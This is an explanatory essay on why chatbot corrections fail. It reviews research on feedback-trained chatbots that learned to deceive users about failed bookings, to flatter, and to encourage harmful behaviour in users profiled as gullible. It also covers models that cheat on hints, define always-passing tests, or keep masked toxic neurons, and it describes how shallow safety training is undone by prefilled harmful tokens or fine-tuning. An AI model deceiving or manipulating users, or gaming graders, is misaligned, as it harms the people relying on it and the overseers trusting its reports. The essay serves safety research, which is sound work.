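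Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Sometimes a question is the right response, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and Composer would have edited less and less without a correction. The developers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

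Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training than in simulated tests, because real users are trying to get work done and object when the model doesn't help. This is plausible for programming, where bad code often fails visibly. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the developers say that monitoring, not users' objections, revealed that the model was asking too many questions, and they don't explain how they discovered the broken calls. Users of a general chatbot also have fewer ways to check an answer than a programmer who can run the code.

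### Manipulating the users who reward it

A needless goodbye is annoying but harmless, but training on ratings might also teach a chatbot to deceive and manipulate people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users in four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
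|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as gambling | To leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
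| Politics | Asks a question that hints at a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except for some in the advice setting. A simulated user rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO. They then used the updated chatbot to generate conversations for the next round.

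Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. One user, who had promised to stay off heroin after an overdose, asked about taking some before a food critic's visit, and the chatbot called it "a great idea". It also encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed harmful behaviour too. A chatbot's replies vary, and if the slightly more permissive ones get better ratings, each round makes it more permissive. The first training examples therefore don't need to contain such extreme advice for the chatbot to end up giving it.

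In these experiments, every user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with most users rewarding responsible answers and a minority rewarding encouragement to do harm. Each user had a stored profile, similar to a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and the profiles of the minority described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while acting normally with everyone else.

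In one pair of conversations, a restaurant owner sends the same message about shouting at his staff and wife. The chatbot offers to explore the causes of his anger when his profile describes him as receptive to feedback. When the profile describes him as easily influenced, the chatbot blames his staff and family and tells him to assert his dominance.

The other 98% of users didn't prevent this because a model's response probabilities depend on the prompt, which here includes the user's profile. If the model can distinguish two groups, good ratings for responsible answers to one group need not change its answers to the other. In a version where half the users rewarded harmful answers, the only difference between the two groups' profiles was that these users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot still learned to tell them apart. It made more mistakes when users' first messages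 differed only subtly or not at all, giving harmful answers in about 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them and 20% of conversations with the rest.

A developer might try to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Williams and colleagues did so in every round, with up to 75% of the examples coming from safety datasets. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the chatbot's test results. On a standard toxicity test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.12, the model trained on the therapy conversations scored 0.18, and the one that also received safety data scored 0.04. The model with safety data therefore looked safer than the original, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the model trained without safety data scored 0.10, so this test would not have revealed its harmful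 behaviour either.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations before training and exclude harmful ones. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, a graded scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples in KTO. These filters often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting they led to displacement, where the chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the chatbot remarked that subtitles can be tiring and didn't mention the error.

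In this setting, the judge had access to the failed tool calls and instructions explaining that hiding an error from the user was deceptive, but it still missed many of the subtler deceptive replies. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot learned to produce harmful answers. The remaining borderline conversations were evidently enough to teach the chatbot which kind of answer earned better ratings.

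These experiments show that such behaviour can emerge, but not how often it would emerge in a real product. A language model that imitates a gullible user may reward things that few gullible people would. The researchers acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic, because the booking tool always failed and harmful choices in the advice setting reliably led to good experiences. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since a small group of real users who give such ratings would be enough. That is a fair point about the number of users, but it assumes that the model can recognise them and that nothing else in the reward outweighs their ratings.

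### Letting another signal overrule the ratings

In the main experiments by Williams and colleagues, users' ratings were almost the only signal that distinguished good answers from bad ones. Companies can combine several rewards, and ratings can remain useful if another reward can overrule them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI still described ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-down is therefore a good reason to investigate an answer, but a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that an answer was right. Hostile users, as described earlier, can also distort training on ratings.

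The developers of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger use predicted user reactions only to help select responses for training. *CharacterFlywheel* explains that the main reward comes from the preferences of trained annotators, because signals from users remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The developers also exclude pairs of responses that differ too much in length or number of emojis, to prevent the reward model from favouring those features. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement. But engagement also measures how users react, so this result doesn't show that the chatbots became more honest or accurate.

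How the developer combines the rewards can affect whether unwanted behaviour appears. In the training on hearts, each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness score didn't directly discourage unnecessary goodbyes in answers to the hearts prompts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A farewell could then earn a reward at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.

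The second signal also has to detect the fault that the ratings reward. If a chatbot makes a false claim about a booking, the developer can check the tool's record and reject the reply regardless of the user's rating. No such record exists for flattery, so the second signal is usually an annotator's or another model's opinion, which may share the users' bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with automatic judges. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and trained a small Llama model with GRPO on the judges' scores. After 1,000 steps, models trained with judges that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately with users 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with judges that de-emphasised them. The effect was modest, and values chosen at random shifted the results in both directions.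 But a developer who asks a judge to reward supportive answers could reinforce the same flattery that users reward with a thumbs-up.

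## What changes inside the model when a behaviour is suppressed?

A chatbot that rarely insults people after a correction may have lost the tendency, or may only express it less often. To find out which, researchers examine the numbers the model computes while producing its reply. They often find that training leaves the components behind an unwanted behaviour in place but changes how active they are. Whether this matters depends on what can reactivate them.

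### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its internal state. The state passes through a series of layers that each add something to it, and the final state determines the scores for the next token. Much of what the layers add comes from units called neurons. Each neuron has two lists of weights, a key k and a value v, and adds

f(k · x) × v

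to the state x. The inner product k · x measures how well the state matches the key. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into values close to zero. The key therefore determines when the neuron is active, and the value determines what it contributes. If the value points in the direction of swear words, the neuron makes swearing more likely whenever it is active.

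A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. They run labelled comments through the model, record the states, and look for a direction that separates toxic comments from harmless ones. If the probe also works on new comments, the states contain information about toxicity. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), emphasises that the model may not use this information when it writes.

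Researchers test which parts of a model's computation affect its output by changing one part and observing the result. They can subtract a direction from the model's internal state, delete neurons, or use *activation patching*, which gives a neuron the activity it has in another version of the model. If subtracting the toxicity direction makes the text milder, that direction influences toxicity. Barez and colleagues warn that such a change may also affect other features, so a successful intervention doesn't explain the whole mechanism.

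### How DPO made a small model less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used these techniques on GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They selected the 128 neurons whose values were closest in direction to the probe and calculated which tokens some of them promoted. One promoted swear words, and another promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting the value of one of these neurons from the last layer's state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

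Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, while perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the parameters barely changed. The cosine similarity between each set of weights before and after training, where 1 means the same direction, was above 0.99, including for the keys and values of the toxic neurons. These neurons could still promote swear words, but they had become less active.

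Training slightly changed many neurons in the earlier layers. Together, these changes shifted the internal state away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons contributed less. Suppose the dot product of a toxic neuron's key k and the internal state x was 2 before training. If the shift lowers it to 0.2, the neuron adds very little, although its own weights are the same. Lee and colleagues suspect that training made small changes to many neurons because of the KL penalty.

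They multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten to restore the toxicity. In the example, this would raise k · x from 0.2 back to 2. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, almost exactly its original level, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. The toxic neurons evidently still worked. However, a user can't make this edit, and such a large change might make a neuron more influential than it had ever been. The matching scores therefore don't prove that the original behaviour returned unchanged.

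### A few neurons or most of them?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. They studied four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's improvement in GPT-2 medium and between 2.5% and 17% in the others. In Llama, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, the change should have produced most of the improvement.

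The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. In each model, 52% to 58% of the neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity, and the others changed in a way that increased it. Some of the reductions came from neurons that promoted toxicity becoming less active, and others came from neurons with values pointing away from toxicity becoming more active.

When the researchers patched all the helpful neurons, toxicity fell to 0.278 in Llama and to 0.138 in Mistral-7B, where DPO had reached 0.191. Some reduction was likely, since they had selected neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. The result is more useful as evidence of how widely the effect is spread, because the selection included about 239,000 neurons in Llama.

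Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the model could reactivate them. That is possible, but a change spread over so many neurons might instead be hard to undo by accident, because disturbing a few would have little effect. Their main experiments don't settle this, because they reduce toxicity in the original model rather than try to restore it in the trained one.

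Other research points to a few decisive components. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes work in which a very small set of "safety neurons" governed safety behaviour, most of them in the early attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Barez and colleagues also describe a single direction in the model's internal state that strongly affects refusal. Researchers obtain it by subtracting the average state on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. These findings may be compatible with a widely spread effect on toxicity, because a refusal can depend on one choice at the start of a reply, while toxicity depends on word choice throughout.

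### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues had already proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) that fine-tuning usually leaves an ability intact and adds a "wrapper", a small change that alters how the model uses that ability. They tested this on artificial tasks, where they knew what the model had learned.

In one task, a small model first learned to count letters in a string, usually the letter "a". The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b", on strings that always contained one more "b" than "a". The model could solve this by counting the "a"s as before and adding one. After fine-tuning with small steps, it performed poorly on the original task, but deleting only 5 to 15 neurons improved its performance. A probe could still read the number of "a"s from its internal states. Larger steps changed the original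 ability more.

Another experiment was closer to correcting a chatbot's habit. The researchers trained small models to write simple stories, some with a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then trained them to write twists again, alongside a control model that had never seen any. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, for the most effective of three ways of suppressing them:

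| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then fine-tuned to avoid them (two step sizes) | 12% | 44–56% | 69–81% | 75–81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All the models in the table started at 12%, so one could not have told from this measure alone which of them had learned to write twists. The faster return suggests that part of the ability survived. But nearly all of the paper's percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps may be two to four stories. The training loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

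Later work on language models supports the idea that training can mask an ability, but shows that the change inside the model isn't always small. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning hardly disturbed the overall geometry of the internal states. But the change was substantial when measured with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each state down into a few active features from a large set. Some of that change may be an artefact, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and Barez and colleagues note that current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Any claim that training barely changed a model, including the one based on cosine similarities for GPT-2, therefore depends on the measure used.

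*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) describes the reverse case, where training masked a desirable behaviour. Models trained to reason had become less safe. Special prompts restored only part of their safety, but removing components related to reasoning from the R1 models restored it fully. Training can evidently hide a correction as well as a fault. The 2026 review still presents the wrapper account of safety training as something researchers have argued, which seems about right because much of the direct evidence comes from small models.

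### Safety training in the first few tokens

A correction can also be shallow because it affects only the beginning of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which had no such training. They gave each pair of models 330 harmful requests with prewritten harmful answers and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token of the answer. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later. On the same requests, the safety-trained Llama began 96% of its own replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

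Lowering the probability of only the first token is enough to make a whole reply rare. In the earlier four-token example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.0005 makes the reply a thousand times rarer. But if the first token does appear, the other three still follow with a probability of 0.072, as before.

The opening words of a reply strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Llama's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version normally refused almost every request, but it produced harmful content in 42% of cases when its reply already contained five tokens of a harmful answer.

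Qi and colleagues attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never generates the later harmful tokens, so training never penalises them. They therefore made 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows, and trained Llama on these together with ordinary requests. This reduced the 42% to 2.8%, with only a small loss of general quality.

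*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) confirms that the depth of suppression depends on the training method. It compared how strongly standard DPO and training in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Standard DPO had some effect deep in the response, but a much weaker one. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression across three models averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training.

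*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model's internal states can reflect harm in a response without changing what the model writes. When the researchers inserted certain tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a probe of the states at those tokens could clearly distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, and the distinction grew clearer as the response got longer. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the response.

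All of this concerns refusals, which usually open in one of a few standard ways, while flattery can appear anywhere in a reply. If training on flagged praise mainly changes how a reply begins, a chatbot might stop calling a business plan brilliant in its first sentence but still wrongly conclude that the owner can afford the rent. A developer should check the whole answer, especially its conclusion.

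### Models that never learned the material

Developers can remove unwanted material from the pretraining data instead of suppressing what a model has learned from it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with texts relevant to biological threats. Barez and colleagues report that the researchers trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data, and that filtering could remove such knowledge. The filtered models also resisted relearning it, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering came much closer to removing knowledge than fine-tuning did.

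But this evidence is about knowledge, and behavioural tendencies may be different. A model can't easily reconstruct technical facts it has never read, but it needs no special facts to flatter someone. Praise and agreement are also so common in ordinary text that a filter could hardly remove them without also removing the text a chatbot needs to learn how to congratulate someone. A chatbot can also learn to flatter after pretraining, from users' ratings.

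The story experiment weakly suggests that filtering protects less against habits than against facts. Writing plot twists is more like a habit than a fact, and the control model's earlier training data contained no twists. It learned more slowly than the other models at first, but after 3,000 steps it wrote about as many twists as they did. The model was tiny and was trained directly on twists, so a larger one might behave differently.

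Filtering also helps little after a complaint, because the developer would have to pretrain the model again. Even then, a chatbot that can search the internet might find the missing knowledge there.

### Does the behaviour survive with its components?

The surviving toxic neurons in GPT-2 don't by themselves show that the model still tends to be toxic. A chatbot has to represent insults in some way to moderate a forum or explain why a message was hurtful, so a probe should find toxicity even in a well-corrected model. Surviving components are evidence of a surviving tendency only if ordinary conversation, further training or something else that happens in practice can make them produce the behaviour again.

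Lee and colleagues reactivated the toxic neurons only by editing them, so their experiment doesn't meet this condition. Jain and colleagues used further training with a suitable control, but they trained the models directly on the suppressed behaviour.

The most realistic test comes from Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned the safety-trained models on a harmless task, summarising conversations. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's stayed at about 2%. When they limited how much fine-tuning could change the model, mainly on the first five tokens of each training answer, Llama's rate rose only to 3.2%. Much of the damage in Llama therefore probably came from changes to how its replies began. Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in the opening tokens, but the same task hardly affected it, so training this shallow evidently makes a relapse possible but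 not certain.

Finding no active component for a behaviour is also weak evidence that the behaviour has gone. Swain (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found that features inactive on a harmful prompt can still affect whether a model refuses it. Barez and colleagues add that a model can keep an ability while the components that produce it change during training. Even if a developer found no trace of the old toxic neurons, other neurons might produce insults after the next round of training.

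## Does the behaviour return after further training?

Companies usually train a corrected chatbot further, to add skills or correct the next fault, and they use its outputs as training data for its successors. Any of these steps could undo the correction. He and colleagues tested this on their cheating model, the earlier example of strong suppression, using the two kinds of further training described there. They repeated the tests on a second model that misbehaved more broadly.

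### A cheating model and a broadly harmful one

To create the cheating model, the researchers took 2,000 multiple-choice questions with worked reasoning and put a misleading hint before 80% of them. The hint was an expert's opinion, a system note, metadata, or code that seemed to belong to an automatic grader. They inserted sentences in the middle of the reasoning that mention the hint, express a decision to follow it, and then continue as if nothing had happened.

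The other model was trained on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. None of these examples contained harmful advice, but the model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to a user who was bored. A judge model rated 29.5% of its answers as harmful, compared with about 1.5% before this training. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow task *emergent misalignment*.

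The two faults need different corrections. Cheating has a recognisable trigger, so the researchers paired 1,000 questions containing hints with honest reasoning and the right answers. The harmful answers have no specific trigger, so the researchers used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by another model, Claude Opus 4.6.

### How PEARL trains recovery

He and colleagues suspected that GRPO's correction would be fragile, for much the same reason that Qi and colleagues gave for shallow refusals. Once the model mostly answers honestly, it hardly ever starts to follow a hint, so it gets little practice in abandoning such reasoning. If later training makes it start following hints more often again, it may continue that reasoning as it did before.

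The researchers' own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), gives the model practice at recovering from a bad beginning. Before the correction, they sample 50 answers to each question from the faulty model and keep those in which it cheats. During training, they cut a stored answer at a random point within its first 256 tokens and have the current model continue it several times. The reward is +1 for a continuation that reaches the right answer and −1 for one that reaches the planted answer. The update changes only the probabilities of the continuation, so the model doesn't learn to write the bad beginning.

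PEARL discards continuations that end in other wrong answers. If these earned zero, they would score above average in a group where the other continuations cheated, and training would reinforce random mistakes. PEARL also compares continuations only with others from the same starting point, and mixes them with complete answers the model writes from scratch.

The researchers also tried a supervised version called prefix fine-tuning. It uses the same unfinished bad answers, but adds a fixed corrective sentence and a prepared good answer for the model to imitate. This resembles the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used to deepen safety training.

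The table shows how often the corrected versions of GPT-OSS-20B cheated. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Correction | Immediately after | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Prefix fine-tuning | 8.4% | – | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
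| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Gradient ascent, the reversed training step, reduced cheating only from 70.3% to 44.7%. PEARL had the lowest cheating rate at every stage. It also preserved the most ability, with 55.4% of the hinted questions answered correctly, compared with 51.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

The corrections changed the reasoning as well as the final letter. In a small check with 30 hinted questions, a judge model read only the reasoning and identified the answer it pointed to. Before correction, 33% of the correct final answers followed reasoning that pointed to the planted option. Every correction method reduced this to 7% or less.

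### Harmless training sometimes brings cheating back

The unrelated examples were 3,000 mathematics problems and 3,000 programming problems with worked solutions. Training on them roughly doubled the cheating rate for all three methods in the table.

The absolute increases were small, however. The exploit rate covers only the 110 or so of the 200 test questions that the models answered correctly without a hint, so the rise after supervised fine-tuning amounts to about five more questions per run. All three models also still cheated much less than the original GPT-OSS-20B, whose exploit rate was 26.1%. The harmless training may therefore have restored part of the original model's tendency to cheat, rather than the cheating that the researchers had added.

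On Qwen3-4B, the same training had little effect on cheating for two of the methods. The rate rose from 3.9% to 4.5% in the model corrected with supervised fine-tuning, and from 1.6% to 4.0% in the one corrected with PEARL. GRPO had failed on this smaller model, leaving cheating at 74.8% and damaging its accuracy. In that case, the reasoning examples lowered the rate to 5.2%, probably because they restored the model's ability to solve problems and so gave it an alternative to using the hint.

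The broad misbehaviour didn't return after the reasoning examples either. Harmful answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the model corrected by supervised fine-tuning, and stayed below 1% in those corrected with GRPO or PEARL. Perhaps mathematics problems affect cheating more than they affect advice for a bored user because mathematics and cheating both involve reasoning towards an answer. He and colleagues tested only one unrelated dataset, so other harmless training could have different effects.

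### Retraining on the original fault

None of the corrections held after further training on 2,000 examples of cheating. Even PEARL's cheating rate rose to 21.8%, though this was still below the original model's. Prefix fine-tuning was no more durable than ordinary fine-tuning, so training on unfinished bad answers doesn't seem to help unless the model has to work out for itself how to recover from them.

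PEARL also had the advantage of more computation, because it sampled up to three times as many answers per question as GRPO. When the researchers ran GRPO with eight answers per question instead of four, its cheating rate after 2,000 examples was "over 20%", which could be close to PEARL's result. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from the additional sampling.

The result also depends on the model. On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning and PEARL both had cheating rates of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the fine-tuned model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He and colleagues suggest that plain fine-tuning works well here because its examples directly target the hint. A developer who can describe exactly when a fault occurs may not need the more complicated method.

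PEARL's lead was much clearer on the broad fault. The next table shows the share of harmful answers after more training on insecure code, with an untouched model in the first row for comparison. In this test, GRPO and PEARL both started from a briefly fine-tuned model.

| Earlier correction | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
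| Fine-tuning on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuning on safety answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

All the corrected models became harmful more slowly than the original one, even those that had received only supervised fine-tuning. If correction had only suppressed the old tendency, it would probably return faster than an untouched model could learn it, as plot twists did in the story experiment by Jain and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because the corrected models had also received safety training that the original hadn't. The researchers' full results for cheating include no such control, so the 35.5% and 36.3% are harder to interpret.

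The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers changed the questions or the judge. The main figures come from eight questions graded by GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the rewards for GRPO and PEARL. On 48 other questions, the rates after 18,000 examples were 10.4% for fine-tuning on safety answers, 5.9% for GRPO and 2.0% for PEARL. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the rates on the original questions were 13.3%, 6.5% and 0.5%.

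The main comparison understates how well GRPO can work. GRPO without the initial fine-tuning left 0.25% of answers harmful, compared with 0.13% for PEARL. When both methods sampled 24 answers per question, GRPO ended at 1.5% after 18,000 examples and PEARL at 0.12%. PEARL was still more durable, but a company that could do the extra sampling would get most of the benefit from GRPO.

### Planted faults and natural ones

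He and colleagues planted the cheating in a short training run at the end of the model's development. A chatbot's flattery may instead come from years of text, ratings and reward models, and many stages of training may have reinforced it. Flattery could therefore be harder to suppress than a planted fault and more likely to return, because ordinary further training would probably contain more of the same influences. But it could also return less readily than a planted fault does in retraining tests, because a laboratory can reactivate a planted fault with the exact data that created it, while a customer who fine-tunes a model has no such dataset for flattery.

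The planted faults aren't entirely artificial. The original Qwen3-4B already followed hints 19.8% of the time, so the researchers strengthened an existing tendency in both models, and the best corrections reduced it far below its natural level. They argue that similar faults can arise in normal training, and that they used planted triggers only to study them under controlled conditions. The harmful answers are closer to a natural fault than the cheating is, since the insecure code contained no examples of them. The strength of this effect varies by model, and it was too weak to study on Qwen3-4B.

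The results are most useful for comparing methods under identical conditions, and are a poor guide to how quickly a real product's flattery will return. They also rely on clear faults, because PEARL needs a judge that can identify bad answers and score recoveries from them. The researchers had an answer key for cheating, but the judge might miss subtle cases of flattery, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation of their method.

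### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI has described a fault that nobody introduced on purpose. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to check the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider this especially alarming at the time.

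Both the company and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. The creatures appeared mainly in metaphors and were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so its responses contained, on average, almost 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

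To find the cause, the company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for a Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The developers had wanted playful language and had unintentionally rewarded one form of it.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain the remaining third of the mentions. OpenAI tracked the two words during training and found that their use increased by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. The company describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contain the habit, the model produces more such answers, and some of these become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5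 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were similar tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Small experiments suggest how recycling could have helped the habit spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then counted goblins under others. After training with a "playful mentor" prompt, which sounds similar to Nerdy, the mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others, so the habit was largely confined to the prompt used in training. But they also trained some models on goblins with no system prompt before training them again under a particular one. This earlier stage reduced the average gap across three such prompts from 63.5 to 4.8 points.

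General fine-tuning data that mentioned goblins often could have had the same effect at OpenAI, making later Nerdy rewards spread further. This is only a possible explanation, because Zhao and colleagues used supervised training on answers that always contained the word, in models of at most eight billion parameters, while OpenAI's reward favoured the word only indirectly.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. Retiring Nerdy made its prompt unavailable but didn't in itself remove anything the model had learned. GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had begun before the company found the cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn made of text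 characters, he got something more like a goblin. Users of the model's coding version posted that it kept calling software bugs goblins and gremlins, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026).

Nobody had yet corrected the training that produced GPT-5.5, so it is not a clear case of relapse as defined earlier. But it shows how a fault can seem to decline in the product while the data for the next model strengthen it. Results from He et al. suggest that correcting GPT-5.4's answers better might not have helped for long, since 2,000 examples of cheating brought back much of the cheating in every corrected version of GPT-OSS-20B.

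### An instruction against goblins or a change in training

OpenAI responded to the goblins by instructing GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder). For future models, it removed the reward that favoured mentioning these creatures and filtered training data containing their names.

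Of these measures, only the instruction could help GPT-5.5 immediately, but like any instruction, it did not change the model's tendency. To follow it, the model must also judge whether a creature is relevant, which is easy for a question about pigeons but less clear when a user wants playful prose.

Instructions vary greatly in how well they override a trained habit. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. An instruction to refuse reduced this to 26.2%, whereas the original model had accepted none. In another experiment, they trained the model on programming problems with a faulty grader, and it learned to define its own test that always passed. It did this in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited it, so the prohibition evidently didn't help.

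Removing the reward and filtering the data address the causes that OpenAI identified. If they work, the next model will use fewer creature metaphors in every product, with or without an instruction. However, this kind of correction takes effect only in a model trained after the company has found the cause. OpenAI first noticed the words in November 2025 but connected them with Nerdy only after GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training.

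Filtering was also unusually easy here, because a program can search for "goblin". Staff still had to distinguish verbal tics from legitimate mentions of frogs, and a word list misses any creature nobody thought to include. Flattery can't be filtered with a word list, and removing the reward for it might mean giving up users' ratings altogether.

A developer can also try to prevent a habit from spreading before knowing what it will be. Zhao and colleagues trained a model under one system prompt while penalising changes to how it answers without a system prompt. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty lowered the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%. The rate under the training prompt stayed above 60%. In the programming experiment, the same approach nearly eliminated cheating under all four prompts tested, including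 the training prompt, and kept the gains in accuracy. The penalty might have confined OpenAI's goblins to Nerdy users. But like the KL penalty, it would also preserve any fault the model already had without a system prompt.

### Did the goblins go away?

OpenAI wrote on 29 April 2026 that its changes to rewards and data make goblins "less likely to over-appear", but it didn't report how often a model trained after those changes mentions them. Its measurements end with GPT-5.5, which the changes came too late to affect. OpenAI made both changes together, so a later drop wouldn't show whether the reward or the recycled data had mattered more. Separating their effects would require training otherwise similar models with only one of the changes.

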